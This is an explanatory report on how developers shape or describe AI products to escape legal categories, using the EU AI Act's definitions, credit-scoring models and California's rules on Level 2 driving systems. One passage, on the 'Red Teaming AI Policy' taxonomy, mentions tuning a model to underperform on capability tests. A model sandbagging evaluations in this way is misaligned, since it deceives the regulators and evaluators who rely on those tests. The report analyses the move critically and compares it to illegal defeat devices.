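# How developers define their systems to fall outside AI regulatory categories

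## How AI laws decide what they cover, and what counts as arbitrage

AI laws attach duties to categories. If a product counts as an "AI system", a "high-risk" system or an "autonomous vehicle", its maker may have to test it, document it, register it or keep it off the market. If it falls just outside, the maker has fewer duties or none. Developers know their products better than regulators do, and they can often choose how to build and describe them. Definitional arbitrage means arranging or describing a product so that it falls outside a legal category while doing much the same thing.

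A hypothetical company sells software that ranks CVs. Employers upload applications, a trained model scores them, and a recruiter sees the candidates listed from best to worst. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classifies this as a high-risk system, subject to the strictest duties short of a ban. The company could try to avoid those duties in several ways, any of which might leave the applicants in exactly the same order. It could replace the model with scoring rules that its staff write by hand. It could keep the code and change its brochure to describe the product as a tool for "organising documents". It could change the recruiter's role by adding a button to confirm each score, and call the software an assistant. Or it could lobby to change the law.

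### Scope, exemptions and categories

The AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024, and lawmakers amended it in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up text of the Act as it now stands. A product must meet three conditions before the Act's heavier duties apply to it.

The scope gate has two tests, one technical and one geographical. The product must be an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many other products). The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The product must also have a link to the EU. Selling it there is enough, wherever the seller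 is based, and so is using its output there. A CV tool that runs on servers in Texas and ranks candidates for an office in Lyon is within scope.

The exemptions gate removes some products from the Act's scope. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to those built and put into service solely for scientific research. Testing before a product reaches the market is also exempt, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. Open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. Publishing the CV tool under an open licence would therefore not exempt it.

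The Act sorts the systems it covers into categories. It bans a short list of practices. It treats a system as high-risk either because of its role in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. General-purpose models have separate rules, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Most obligations fall on the provider, who develops a system and markets it under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, who uses it professionally. Much of this classification starts with the provider's own assessment, and a filter lets the provider declare that a system with a listed use is not high-risk. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, blames lobbying by large technology companies and member states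 for the Act's heavy reliance on self-certification.

A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching the high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving regulators misleading answers. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%.

The timetable matters just as much for anyone looking for evidence of arbitrage. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, but the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The CV company has no high-risk duties to escape yet. It may also be able to escape some of them by selling early, because a system already on the market when the duties begin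 stays outside them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

### What the definitions turn on

Legal definitions of AI products rest on a handful of different facts, and each gives a developer something different to adjust.

The most obvious criterion for what an AI law covers is the technique a system uses. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system depends on the word "infers", and the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) exclude software that only executes rules written by people. A spreadsheet that awards two points for a degree and three for experience is probably not an AI system, even if it ranks candidates much as a trained model would.

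Classification depends heavily on stated purpose. Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for certain tasks, and intended purpose means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes most of the evidence used to classify its own system, but it has to describe the purpose consistently, because a salesperson's pitch counts as well as the brochure.

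The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the term "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a regulated product can be high-risk, by making it depend more on the component's intended purpose. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. But lawmakers kept an older alternative, so a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider calls it.

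Other definitions depend on the human's role. The Act bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits, but not tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Some definitions use a measured quantity. The Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

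The last fact is who the firm is. The maximum for each fine is the lower of the two figures for small and medium-sized companies, and the higher for large ones. A small company with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000 for breaching the high-risk duties, while the maximum for a large company is at least €15 million. The user's identity can also decide a system's category. Annex III lists tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim only when they are used by or on behalf of law enforcement bodies.

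### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Tax lawyers have long distinguished lawful avoidance from unlawful evasion. The CV company avoids the high-risk duties if it deletes its scoring function, but evades them if it keeps the trained model and tells a regulator that the software contains none. The new brochure and the confirm button are harder to classify. Legal scholars use the word "avoision" for conduct of this kind, which follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They usually cite Katz's *Ill-Gotten Gains*, a 1996 book on evasion, blackmail and similar puzzles of law and morality, though the word had already appeared in the title of the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Tax avoision* (1979).

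Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, applied the idea to the AI Act. They looked for ways through the law, as a security tester does with a computer system, and sorted the strategies into a taxonomy whose three tiers match the three gates. To be included, a strategy had to comply with the letter of the Act, run contrary to its intent in some way, and make economic sense for the firm. On the last point, they cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs.

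| Tier | What the firm escapes | Moves the taxonomy predicts | Earlier parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The whole Act | Put a human reviewer or a layer of rule-based software on top of a model; run the model abroad and send only a person's decision into the EU | After the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals instead |
| Exemptions | All or some duties | Structure commercial work as research; release a model openly but withhold what others need to use it | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
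| Categories | The heavier duties | Present an education product as a general-purpose model; choose unflattering benchmarks; write narrow intended uses, so that a customer with other plans becomes the provider | Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck and not as a passenger car |

The entries in the third column are mostly hypotheses. Yew and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that there was "(so far) little documentation of avoision in the wild" for the Act, which is why they drew their parallels from whaling and car design. This gap is unsurprising, since the high-risk duties have been delayed. A prediction that firms will do something, however plausible, should therefore carry much less weight than a filing, contract or court record showing that a firm did it. For instance, Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects companies to split up, modularise or rebrand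 high-risk systems without materially reducing harm, but gives no example.

The criteria are also harder to apply than they look. One predicted move is to tune a model to underperform on capability tests, which the paper compares to the "defeat devices" that Volkswagen fitted to cheat emissions tests. Those devices were illegal, so the comparison fits evasion rather than arbitrage. The Act's intent is mixed, since its stated aims include both protecting people and supporting innovation, and a move that frustrates the first may serve the second. No court had interpreted the Act when the paper appeared, and the paper acknowledges that judges may close some of the routes it describes. Its taxonomy leaves out lobbying, although that might be the cheapest route for the CV company.

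### Rules, standards and the trouble with "robot"

Drafters choose how much of a definition to settle in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished two kinds of law by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a 90 km/h speed limit, before anyone acts. Courts decide the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, afterwards, when they judge whether a particular driver went too fast. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because each driver has to guess at the answer and each court has to work it out. It therefore makes sense to write rules for situations that recur often and to leave rare or varied ones to standards. Kaplow kept timing separate from detail, since a rule can be crude or very elaborate.

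The AI Act uses both rules and standards. The 10^25 compute threshold is a rule, so engineers know exactly how close they can come to it. The definition of a general-purpose model is a standard because it requires "significant generality", and nobody can be sure that a model falls just outside it. Companies can still act strategically under a standard, because they know their own costs better than the regulator does and can use that advantage when arguing about what was reasonable.

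The July 2026 amendments to the Act added a ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, on marketing AI that generates realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers systems whose design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. Under this standard, a provider cannot avoid the ban by rewriting its marketing material, but there is some doubt about which safeguards are adequate.

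In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) argued that there may be no right definition of a robot or of AI, because the technologies are so varied and change so fast that even a careful definition soon covers too much, too little or the wrong thing. They warned that California defined "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might count as one, and that US vehicle safety standards presumed a human driver and so risked shutting out automated drivers. They advised legislators to regulate behaviour rather than things ("verbs, not nouns"). Where a law must distinguish robots from everything else, they would have courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If a fixed definition is necessary, they would have regulators write it and treat it as temporary.

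They worry mainly about laws that miss their targets by accident, but their advice also applies when developers deliberately avoid coverage. A law against unfair ranking of job applicants would cover the CV company whether it used a neural network or a spreadsheet. The AI Act partly takes this approach. Annex III lists activities such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates, but it covers them only when an "AI system" is "intended to be used" for them. The case-by-case approach has the drawback Kaplow identified. A developer who wants to know before launch whether a duty applies gets no firm answer, and courts usually rule after the harm has occurred.

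### Did the product change, or only its description?

A company that leaves a category is often doing what lawmakers hoped for. The AI Act is supposed to match the weight of its rules to the intensity and scope of the risk, so a company that removes a risky function to reach a lighter tier has responded as intended. Suppose the CV company drops its scores and sells a tool that only copies qualifications into a table, in the order the applications arrived. Applicants no longer face an automated judgement, so it would be odd to call the change a loophole. Categories can also start out too wide. EU lawmakers narrowed "safety component" because they thought the old wording risked making systems high-risk without good reason. Even Yew and colleagues accept that exploitable loopholes sometimes produce socially beneficial innovation.

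The test for arbitrage is whether the function and the risk changed, or only the description. By this test, the new brochure counts as arbitrage, at least if employers still use the product to rank candidates. Whether the confirm button does depends on how recruiters use it. A recruiter with the time, information and authority to overrule a score may catch its errors, but people tend to over-rely on machine advice, and approving every score in two seconds doesn't help the applicant. Hand-written rules are also hard to classify. Employers can read and challenge them, which is a real gain, but if the company's staff simply copied what the old model had learned, its biases remain in a form the Act doesn't cover. Lobbying changes the category and leaves the product as it was, so whether it counts as arbitrage depends on whether the old wording covered too much.

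Tax law offers a precedent for judging the arrangement rather than the motive. In 1935 the US Supreme Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, but ruled against Evelyn Gregory because her corporate reorganisation had no business purpose beyond the tax saving. *The Intent to Avoid Tax* describes how courts came to disavow any concern with that intent and to look at business purpose, substance and economic effect. This approach suits AI products well, because one design choice can have both an innocent engineering reason and a convenient legal result, and outsiders can rarely tell which came first. The evidence is still hard to get, because the company that classified the product usually holds the figures that would settle the matter, such as how often reviewers overturn a score or what customers do with the product.

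## Whether software counts as an AI system at all

The AI Act's rules for AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition in Article 3(1), so a provider can avoid all of them by keeping its software outside that definition. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for providers, therefore starts with the question of whether the product is an AI system. A provider that answers no can stop there, and the Act doesn't require it to tell anyone.

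### Seven elements, of which two matter most

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little software.

| Element | How the Commission reads it | What it keeps out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Machine-based" | Runs on hardware and software | No software |
| "Varying levels of autonomy" | Works with some independence from people | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
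| "May exhibit adaptiveness" | Can go on learning in use, but need not | Nothing |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Pursues goals that developers encoded or that its behaviour reveals | Very little |
| "Infers" how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning, or reasons from knowledge that experts encoded | Software that only executes rules people wrote |
| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Very little |
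| Influence on "physical or virtual environments" | Affects objects or digital spaces | Very little |

The threshold for autonomy is low. If a clerk types in an applicant's income and the software works out a score by itself, the software has enough autonomy to qualify. This holds even if a manager reviews the score afterwards, since the Commission counts a hiring recommendation as an output even when people then evaluate it. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, Ebers (2024) complained that the definition sets no minimum level of autonomy and so covers almost all software.

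Whether software is excluded therefore depends mostly on the word "infers". Engineers often use it to mean that a finished model turns an input into an output. The Commission's reading also includes the building phase, in which software derives a model from data. A model that learned from past cases therefore still counts, even if it has not changed since. Under Recital 12, which explains the definition, inference must also go beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling.

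The line between inference and hand-written rules is hard to draw for expert systems, which apply knowledge that specialists have written down as rules and facts. In its guidelines, the Commission gives early medical diagnosis programs as an example of AI because they reason from encoded knowledge to a conclusion. It later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two kinds apart.

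### Why the list of techniques went

The Commission's original 2021 proposal instead defined an AI system as software that developers had built with a technique listed in an annex and that produced outputs for human-defined objectives. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

Barczentewicz and Mueller argued in *More Than Meets The AI* (2021), a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that this covered most software, including basic linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. One of their examples was a school that uses an Excel macro to check whether a candidate's postcode lies in its catchment area. On their reading, the macro was a "logic-based" system that helped decide admissions, and therefore a high-risk AI system.

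Lawmakers replaced the list with a definition that, as Ebers notes, adapts one from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. According to Agent Liability EU, an online compliance guide, they made the change deliberately to exclude conventional software. Recital 12 supports this, since it distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems". Under the recital, the definition should also be flexible as the technology develops, which would have been difficult with a closed list of techniques.

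The school's macro is now almost certainly outside the definition. Regression is harder to classify because the final text no longer mentions statistical approaches but doesn't exclude them, and regression appears in textbooks on both statistics and machine learning.

### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

The Commission published its guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. They describe several kinds of software that fall outside it:

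- **Basic data processing** follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are a database query for last month's customers and a dashboard of sales by region.
- **Classical heuristics** are rules of thumb that programmers write in advance, as in a chess program that evaluates positions without having learned from past games.
- **Simple prediction** covers estimates that a basic statistical rule can match, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.
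- **Aids to mathematical optimisation** include a learned shortcut that speeds up a weather simulation, or software that allocates a satellite's bandwidth.

Most of these are uncontroversial, but under the last heading the Commission also mentions "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and lenders have long used it to predict whether a borrower will default. The Commission's sentence could be read as excluding regression itself, or only software that makes such methods run faster.

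In January 2024, seven financial trade associations asked for a wider exclusion. Their paper, the European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024), described credit scores built with logistic regression and decision trees as "rule-based". The associations wanted a recital to say that the Act would cover such techniques only in combination with machine learning. Lawmakers adopted Recital 12 without this statement.

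The associations did better with the guidelines. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed publication. A day later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission had excluded the method, as banks had requested. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, claims some credit for moving the Commission towards a narrower reading in its statement *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

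The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, rejects that reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that regression is outside the definition only when it serves to improve optimisation. The guidelines contrast software that improves its own computing performance with software that adjusts its "decision making models", and the ICCL puts regression about people's eligibility for benefits in the second group. It also points out that under Recital 12 any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough.

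The ICCL was particularly critical of the Commission's reasons. According to the guidelines, one sign that a system does only basic data processing is that people have used it "for many years". The group called this bizarre, and the Act never mentions a technique's age. Long use does give auditors time to learn how a method fails, but a method's age doesn't reduce the harm to a person who is wrongly refused a loan.

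The financial industry doesn't regard the matter as settled. In *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), written in April on behalf of about 2,500 banks, insurers and other firms, the German Banking Industry Committee warned of signs that the Commission's AI Office might extend the definition to common statistical methods. In July, Hadjistyllis (2026), writing for Europe's actuaries in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, was still asking for an exemption for traditional actuarial techniques.

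### One credit score, built three ways

A hypothetical lender wants to score loan applicants. Annex III lists systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, with an exception for detecting fraud. The lender's product is therefore high-risk if it is an AI system, which depends on how the lender builds it.

In the first version, experienced loan officers write a points table. An applicant gets two points for a permanent job and one for each year at the same address, and loses three for each missed payment. The lender accepts anyone with at least four points. Like the spreadsheet that scores CVs, the table is very probably not an AI system. This is less clear if the officers took their points from a statistical model and rounded them, since the rules then come partly from data.

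The second version uses logistic regression. The lender's analysts choose two variables, and software examines past loans to find the weights that best fit who defaulted. Suppose it finds:

z = −2 − 0.1 × (years in job) + 0.9 × (missed payments)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with five years in a job and one missed payment has a z of −1.6, which gives a 17% chance of default. Without the missed payment, z is −2.5 and the chance falls to about 8%. The finished formula is nearly as simple as the points table, but nobody at the lender chose the 0.9 weight for a missed payment.

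It is unclear whether this version is an AI system. The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) makes the most detailed case against, arguing that such models lack autonomy, adaptiveness and the relevant kind of inference. The adaptiveness argument fails because the Act makes adaptiveness optional, and the autonomy argument is weak because the Commission asks for little autonomy. On inference, the association argues that experts fix the equation in advance and can trace every result. That is true of the equation's form, but its weights come from data, and the Commission's account of supervised learning (learning from labelled examples to predict new cases) describes this process well. On the text of the Act alone, regression seems more likely than not to meet the definition.

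The guidelines nevertheless give the lender a reasonable defence. In *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025), the consultancy Advisense considers logistic regression with manually selected variables and fixed coefficients likely to fall outside the definition, but treats automatic variable selection differently. Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing teams, suggests that a documented self-assessment "may be defensible" for a traditional regression model with a structure people specified in advance.

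In the third version, the lender uses gradient-boosted trees. Software builds a small decision tree that sorts past borrowers by questions such as "more than one missed payment?", then adds a second tree to correct the first one's errors, and continues this way for perhaps several hundred trees. The score combines the results of all the trees. This is machine learning by any usual definition, none of the Commission's exclusions fits it, and Burning Cost states that such a model is an AI system.

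Some of the industry's arguments for excluding logistic regression from the definition of AI would apply equally to boosted trees. Leaseurope stresses that logistic regression is deterministic and doesn't evolve after deployment, but a lender can also freeze a set of trees so that the same applicant always gets the same score. The real difference is that people can read a regression formula more easily than several hundred trees, but the definition in Article 3(1) doesn't mention readability.

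All three versions could refuse the same applicant. If regression is outside the Act, the second lender does not have to meet its requirements on training data and human oversight, but the third does. The German banks reply that they already validate, back-test and audit their models under financial regulation, so the Act would only duplicate this work. But those checks mainly test whether a score predicts default, and a score can predict default well while treating some group of applicants unfairly.

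The actuaries argue more convincingly that firms lose a reason to choose a readable model if it carries the same duties as an opaque one. Ebers makes a similar point about predictable software. This is a good reason to give simple models lighter duties, but it doesn't obviously justify giving them none.

### Wrapping a model in ordinary software

Companies often market ordinary software as AI, a practice known as "AI-washing". Yew and colleagues named the opposite tactic "reverse AI-washing", in which a firm adds a layer of rule-based or traditional software to a model and argues that the result is not an AI system. In one of the two designs they describe, a model processes the input and passes its results to written rules, which produce the final output. In the other, a model generates data in advance, and ordinary software such as a keyword search retrieves it.

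In the credit score example, the first design might use boosted trees to place each applicant in a risk band from A to E, followed by a written rule that the lender refuses bands D and E. The argument that this is traditional software is weak. Recital 12 excludes systems whose rules come *solely* from people, and here the decision depends mostly on rules learned from data. The Commission also looks at the system's architecture and functionality, so the last step doesn't determine whether the system counts as AI. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, split architectures are assessed as a whole, expressly to prevent circumvention. That passage concerns several AI systems working together, but it would be odd to treat a model joined to a few written rules more leniently.

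Even the German banks, which have an interest in a narrow definition, accept that a regression at the end of a longer process can belong to an AI system if other components materially shape the decision, for example by generating the variables it uses. Under that test, a lender could not avoid the definition by having a neural network generate the variables and then feeding them into a simple regression.

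The second design is harder to classify. The lender could run its boosted trees once on every possible combination of answers, store the scores in a table, delete the model and sell the table. No model would be running when a customer applied. But the Commission's definition of basic data processing rules out learning at any stage of a system's life, and the table contains what the trees learned. The argument therefore probably fails here too, although no court has considered it.

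It would be hard to prove whether loan officers or an algorithm filled in a table, because the finished table looks much the same either way. A firm that considers itself outside the Act also has no duty under it to keep the technical records that would show the difference.

Neither Yew and colleagues nor the trade associations and advisers name a vendor that has used either design to escape the Act, or that has dropped the word "AI" from a product for legal reasons. Dropping the word would achieve little on its own, because the definition depends on how software works, not what its maker calls it. The closest documented example is the financial industry's description of regression as "rule-based". The industry used that description openly to persuade lawmakers and officials, and applied it to models that lenders had been using for decades before the Act.

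## Driving automation levels: cars that stay at Level 2

A carmaker can sell software that steers, brakes and changes lanes, yet stay outside California's rules for autonomous vehicles. Those rules cover Level 3 and above on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. The maker largely decides whether its system reaches Level 3, because the level depends on what the maker asks the person in the driver's seat to do.

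### Who has to watch the road

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | May stop watching, but must take over when the system asks |
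| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

In this scheme, driving includes watching for hazards and deciding how to respond to them. At Level 2 the person still does this, even if the car steers, accelerates and brakes for an hour at a time.

The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is whether the driver must watch the road at all times, not how well the car drives. A Level 3 system might work only in slow motorway traffic in dry weather, while a Level 2 system handles roundabouts and city streets. Suppose a maker installs identical software in two cars. In the first car's manual, the maker requires the driver to watch the road at all times. In the second's, the maker allows the driver to read until the car signals them to take over. The first car is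 Level 2 and the second is Level 3, even though both would drive the same way.

The two manuals do create different risks, because nobody is ready to correct the second car's mistakes. A maker that asks for supervision may be honest about what its software needs. A Level 2 designation starts to look like arbitrage when the software drives well enough that people stop paying attention, or when the maker markets it as not needing supervision.

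### What California requires above Level 2

California's Vehicle Code covers technology that can drive a car without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. It excludes driver assistance that cannot do this, such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides who may test or deploy autonomous vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry paying passengers.

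California DMV's newly adopted *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get a permit before it tests on public roads. The company must certify its test drivers as competent, identify each car and software version, and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. It must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It may carry members of the public during testing but may not charge them.

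Charging fares requires further approval. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, says that a company first gets its DMV permit, then applies to the CPUC for a charter-party carrier permit and for entry to an autonomous vehicle programme. If the DMV suspends its permit, the company's authority to carry passengers stops automatically. The process can take months. In August 2026, CPUC (2026) approved a request that the robotaxi company Waymo had filed in January and added to in May.

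Companies in the deployment programmes must also report to the CPUC every quarter. The reports cover trip times and locations, miles travelled, vehicle identification numbers, environmental impact and wheelchair access, according to a November filing in which Tesla (2025) opposed extending this duty to its own service. The companies must also give details of individual incidents, including the type of collision and any citation.

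A permit also lets the state intervene quickly. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The department said the cars posed an "imminent hazard", which in the testing rules means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the department waits for an investigation to finish.

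### Uber's supervised cars

In December 2016 Uber began testing what it called self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under the California Vehicle Code because a person in the driver's seat had to monitor them. A literal reading of the definition gave Uber some support, since nobody thought the cars could drive safely without that person.

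The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticised Uber at the time and restated his objection five years later in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*. He argued that, on Uber's reading, no car that still needed a test driver could be an autonomous vehicle. The legislature's rules for tests with a driver, including the requirement that the driver sit behind the wheel and monitor the car, would then have applied to nothing.

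Smith also argued, based on the wording, that a system under development may have the capability to drive without monitoring before it can do so safely, much as some children can drive a car. The state rejected Uber's position and revoked the cars' registrations, which ended the test.

### Smith's case against Tesla

Smith did not make the same complaint about Tesla in 2016. Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, also needed supervision and gave the company data for development. But Tesla did not call its cars self-driving, and they were on the road mainly because their owners wanted to go somewhere, while Uber's were there to develop and demonstrate the technology.

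Tesla later released a beta version of a more ambitious system, "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), to selected customers. In a letter to the DMV, it described FSD as a Level 2 feature. Smith agreed that this was FSD's *functional* level, the level at which the developer assumes the system can work today. But its *aspirational* level, which the developer hopes it will eventually reach, was higher. Tesla had named the product after that goal, and the "beta" label indicated that the system had not yet reached it.

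Smith also argued that Tesla needed a testing permit because its customers were acting as test drivers. California lets a manufacturer use employees, contractors or other people it designates as test drivers, and expects them to monitor the car and take over. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had explained that the company couldn't test every hardware configuration internally, "hence public beta". Tesla told the customers it chose to keep their hands on the wheel because the software might "do the wrong thing at the worst time".

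J3016 supports part of this reasoning, stating that "it is incorrect to classify" an automated driving feature as driver assistance "simply because on-road testing requires" supervision. The DMV's rules cited an older edition without that sentence when Smith wrote, but the new rules cite the April 2021 edition, which includes it.

### The best reply for Tesla

The weak point in Smith's argument is the word "capability", which could include unsafe driving or only safe driving. If unsafe driving counts, the definition covers many systems that the Vehicle Code expressly excludes, because ordinary lane keeping combined with cruise control can also drive an unwatched car along a road until something goes wrong. If only safe driving counts, FSD is outside the definition, and so were Uber's cars. Smith accepts that a supervised system still in development works much like ordinary driver assistance,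 so the classification has to depend on the developer's goal.

Basing a legal definition on a developer's aims is awkward, because two companies could sell identical software and only the one that had announced its aims would need a permit. That would reward companies for keeping quiet. Tesla can also point out that Toyota, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and many others sell Level 2 systems, which California drivers use without a permit. If every customer who used FSD needed certification as a test driver, Tesla could hardly sell the feature.

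Tesla also argues that supervised driving is safe. In comments to the CPUC in October, Tesla (2025) reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot technology, which includes FSD, compared with one for every 702,000 miles in the United States as a whole. The rates differ ninefold, but they aren't directly comparable, because the national figure covers cars of every age on every kind of road, while Tesla's covers newer cars during the miles when drivers chose to switch the system on. Tesla's figure also reflects the drivers' supervision, so it supports the company's claim about supervised driving better than it supports any claim about the software alone.

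Smith's argument was strongest for the limited beta, when Tesla chose the users and described their role in terms close to the statute's. It is harder to apply to a subscription that any owner can buy. Tesla's defence of the product's name raises another difficulty, because the company justified the name by FSD's future abilities while relying on its present abilities to stay outside the permit rules. In a separate case about its advertising, Tesla argued that "self-driving" was "aspirational" rather than deceptive, according to WardsAuto.

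### Paid rides on a limousine permit

In July 2025 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in California with a driver in each car. By the end of October it had completed more than 40,000 rides, and drivers had engaged FSD at some point in almost all of them. Tesla told the CPUC that it had reported three incidents to federal regulators and that its software had caused none of them. A passenger had opened a door into a cyclist's path, and other vehicles had hit two of its cars from behind.

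This is too little driving to show much. If the average ride was ten miles long, the cars covered about 400,000 miles with passengers, less than the average distance between crashes that Tesla gives for the whole country.

Tesla's ride service in California runs on a charter-party carrier permit. In March 2026 Pat Tsen, a senior official at the California Public Utilities Commission, corrected a podcast host who had called a paid Tesla ride a "robotaxi" trip. "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," Tsen said, according to Electrek, adding that a limousine company would get the same type of permit. The state treats the person behind the wheel as the driver, not as a safety monitor for an automated system.

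| | Waymo | Tesla's California service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person in the driver's seat | None | A Tesla driver |
| CPUC authority | Charter-party carrier permit and autonomous vehicle authorisation | Charter-party carrier permit |
| Quarterly autonomous vehicle reports to the CPUC | Yes | No |
| Federal reports of serious crashes | Yes | Yes |
| May charge fares | Yes | Yes |

Waymo and its rival Zoox also have to tell the CPUC when a car gets stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote intervention, according to the trade site EVXL in *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*. Tesla does not have to report either event. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a driver can usually move a stuck car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in traffic lanes and junctions while waiting for remote staff to confirm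 it was safe to proceed. Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its cars had finished every ride that day.

None of Tesla's CPUC filings reports how often drivers have to correct the software, which would be the more useful figure for a Level 2 service. It would show whether drivers were supervising a nearly finished automated system or doing a large part of the driving themselves.

Tesla's competitors have sought stricter rules for Level 2 services. Waymo asked the CPUC to extend quarterly reporting to carriers that use Level 2 systems, and to stop them from calling their services "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Uber, which had once argued that its own supervised cars were not autonomous, wanted rules against misleading claims that Level 2 cars are autonomous. Both companies have a commercial interest in burdening Tesla, though that does not make their proposals wrong.

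Tesla accepted driver training and advance notice to passengers, but opposed both of Waymo's proposals. It argued that reporting would "conflate distinct technologies" and give the CPUC a lot of data of little value, and that advertising law already covered names. It also argued that the CPUC's authority over autonomous vehicles didn't extend to either subject. In the same February filing, Tesla described its service in Austin, Texas, as "autonomous". The ride-hailing company Lyft agreed that Level 2 cars should stay outside the CPUC's autonomous vehicle programmes.

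The proposed decision of September 2026 covers exemptions, suspended permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. It has no section on Level 2 services, so it would leave Tesla's position unchanged.

### The marketing decision

The DMV has had more success with Tesla's advertising. In November 2023 it accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to Tesla's claim that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

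Tesla replied that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. An administrative law judge rejected this argument and found that Tesla's choice of names belonged to an "unlawful tradition" of using deliberate ambiguity to mislead buyers (Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

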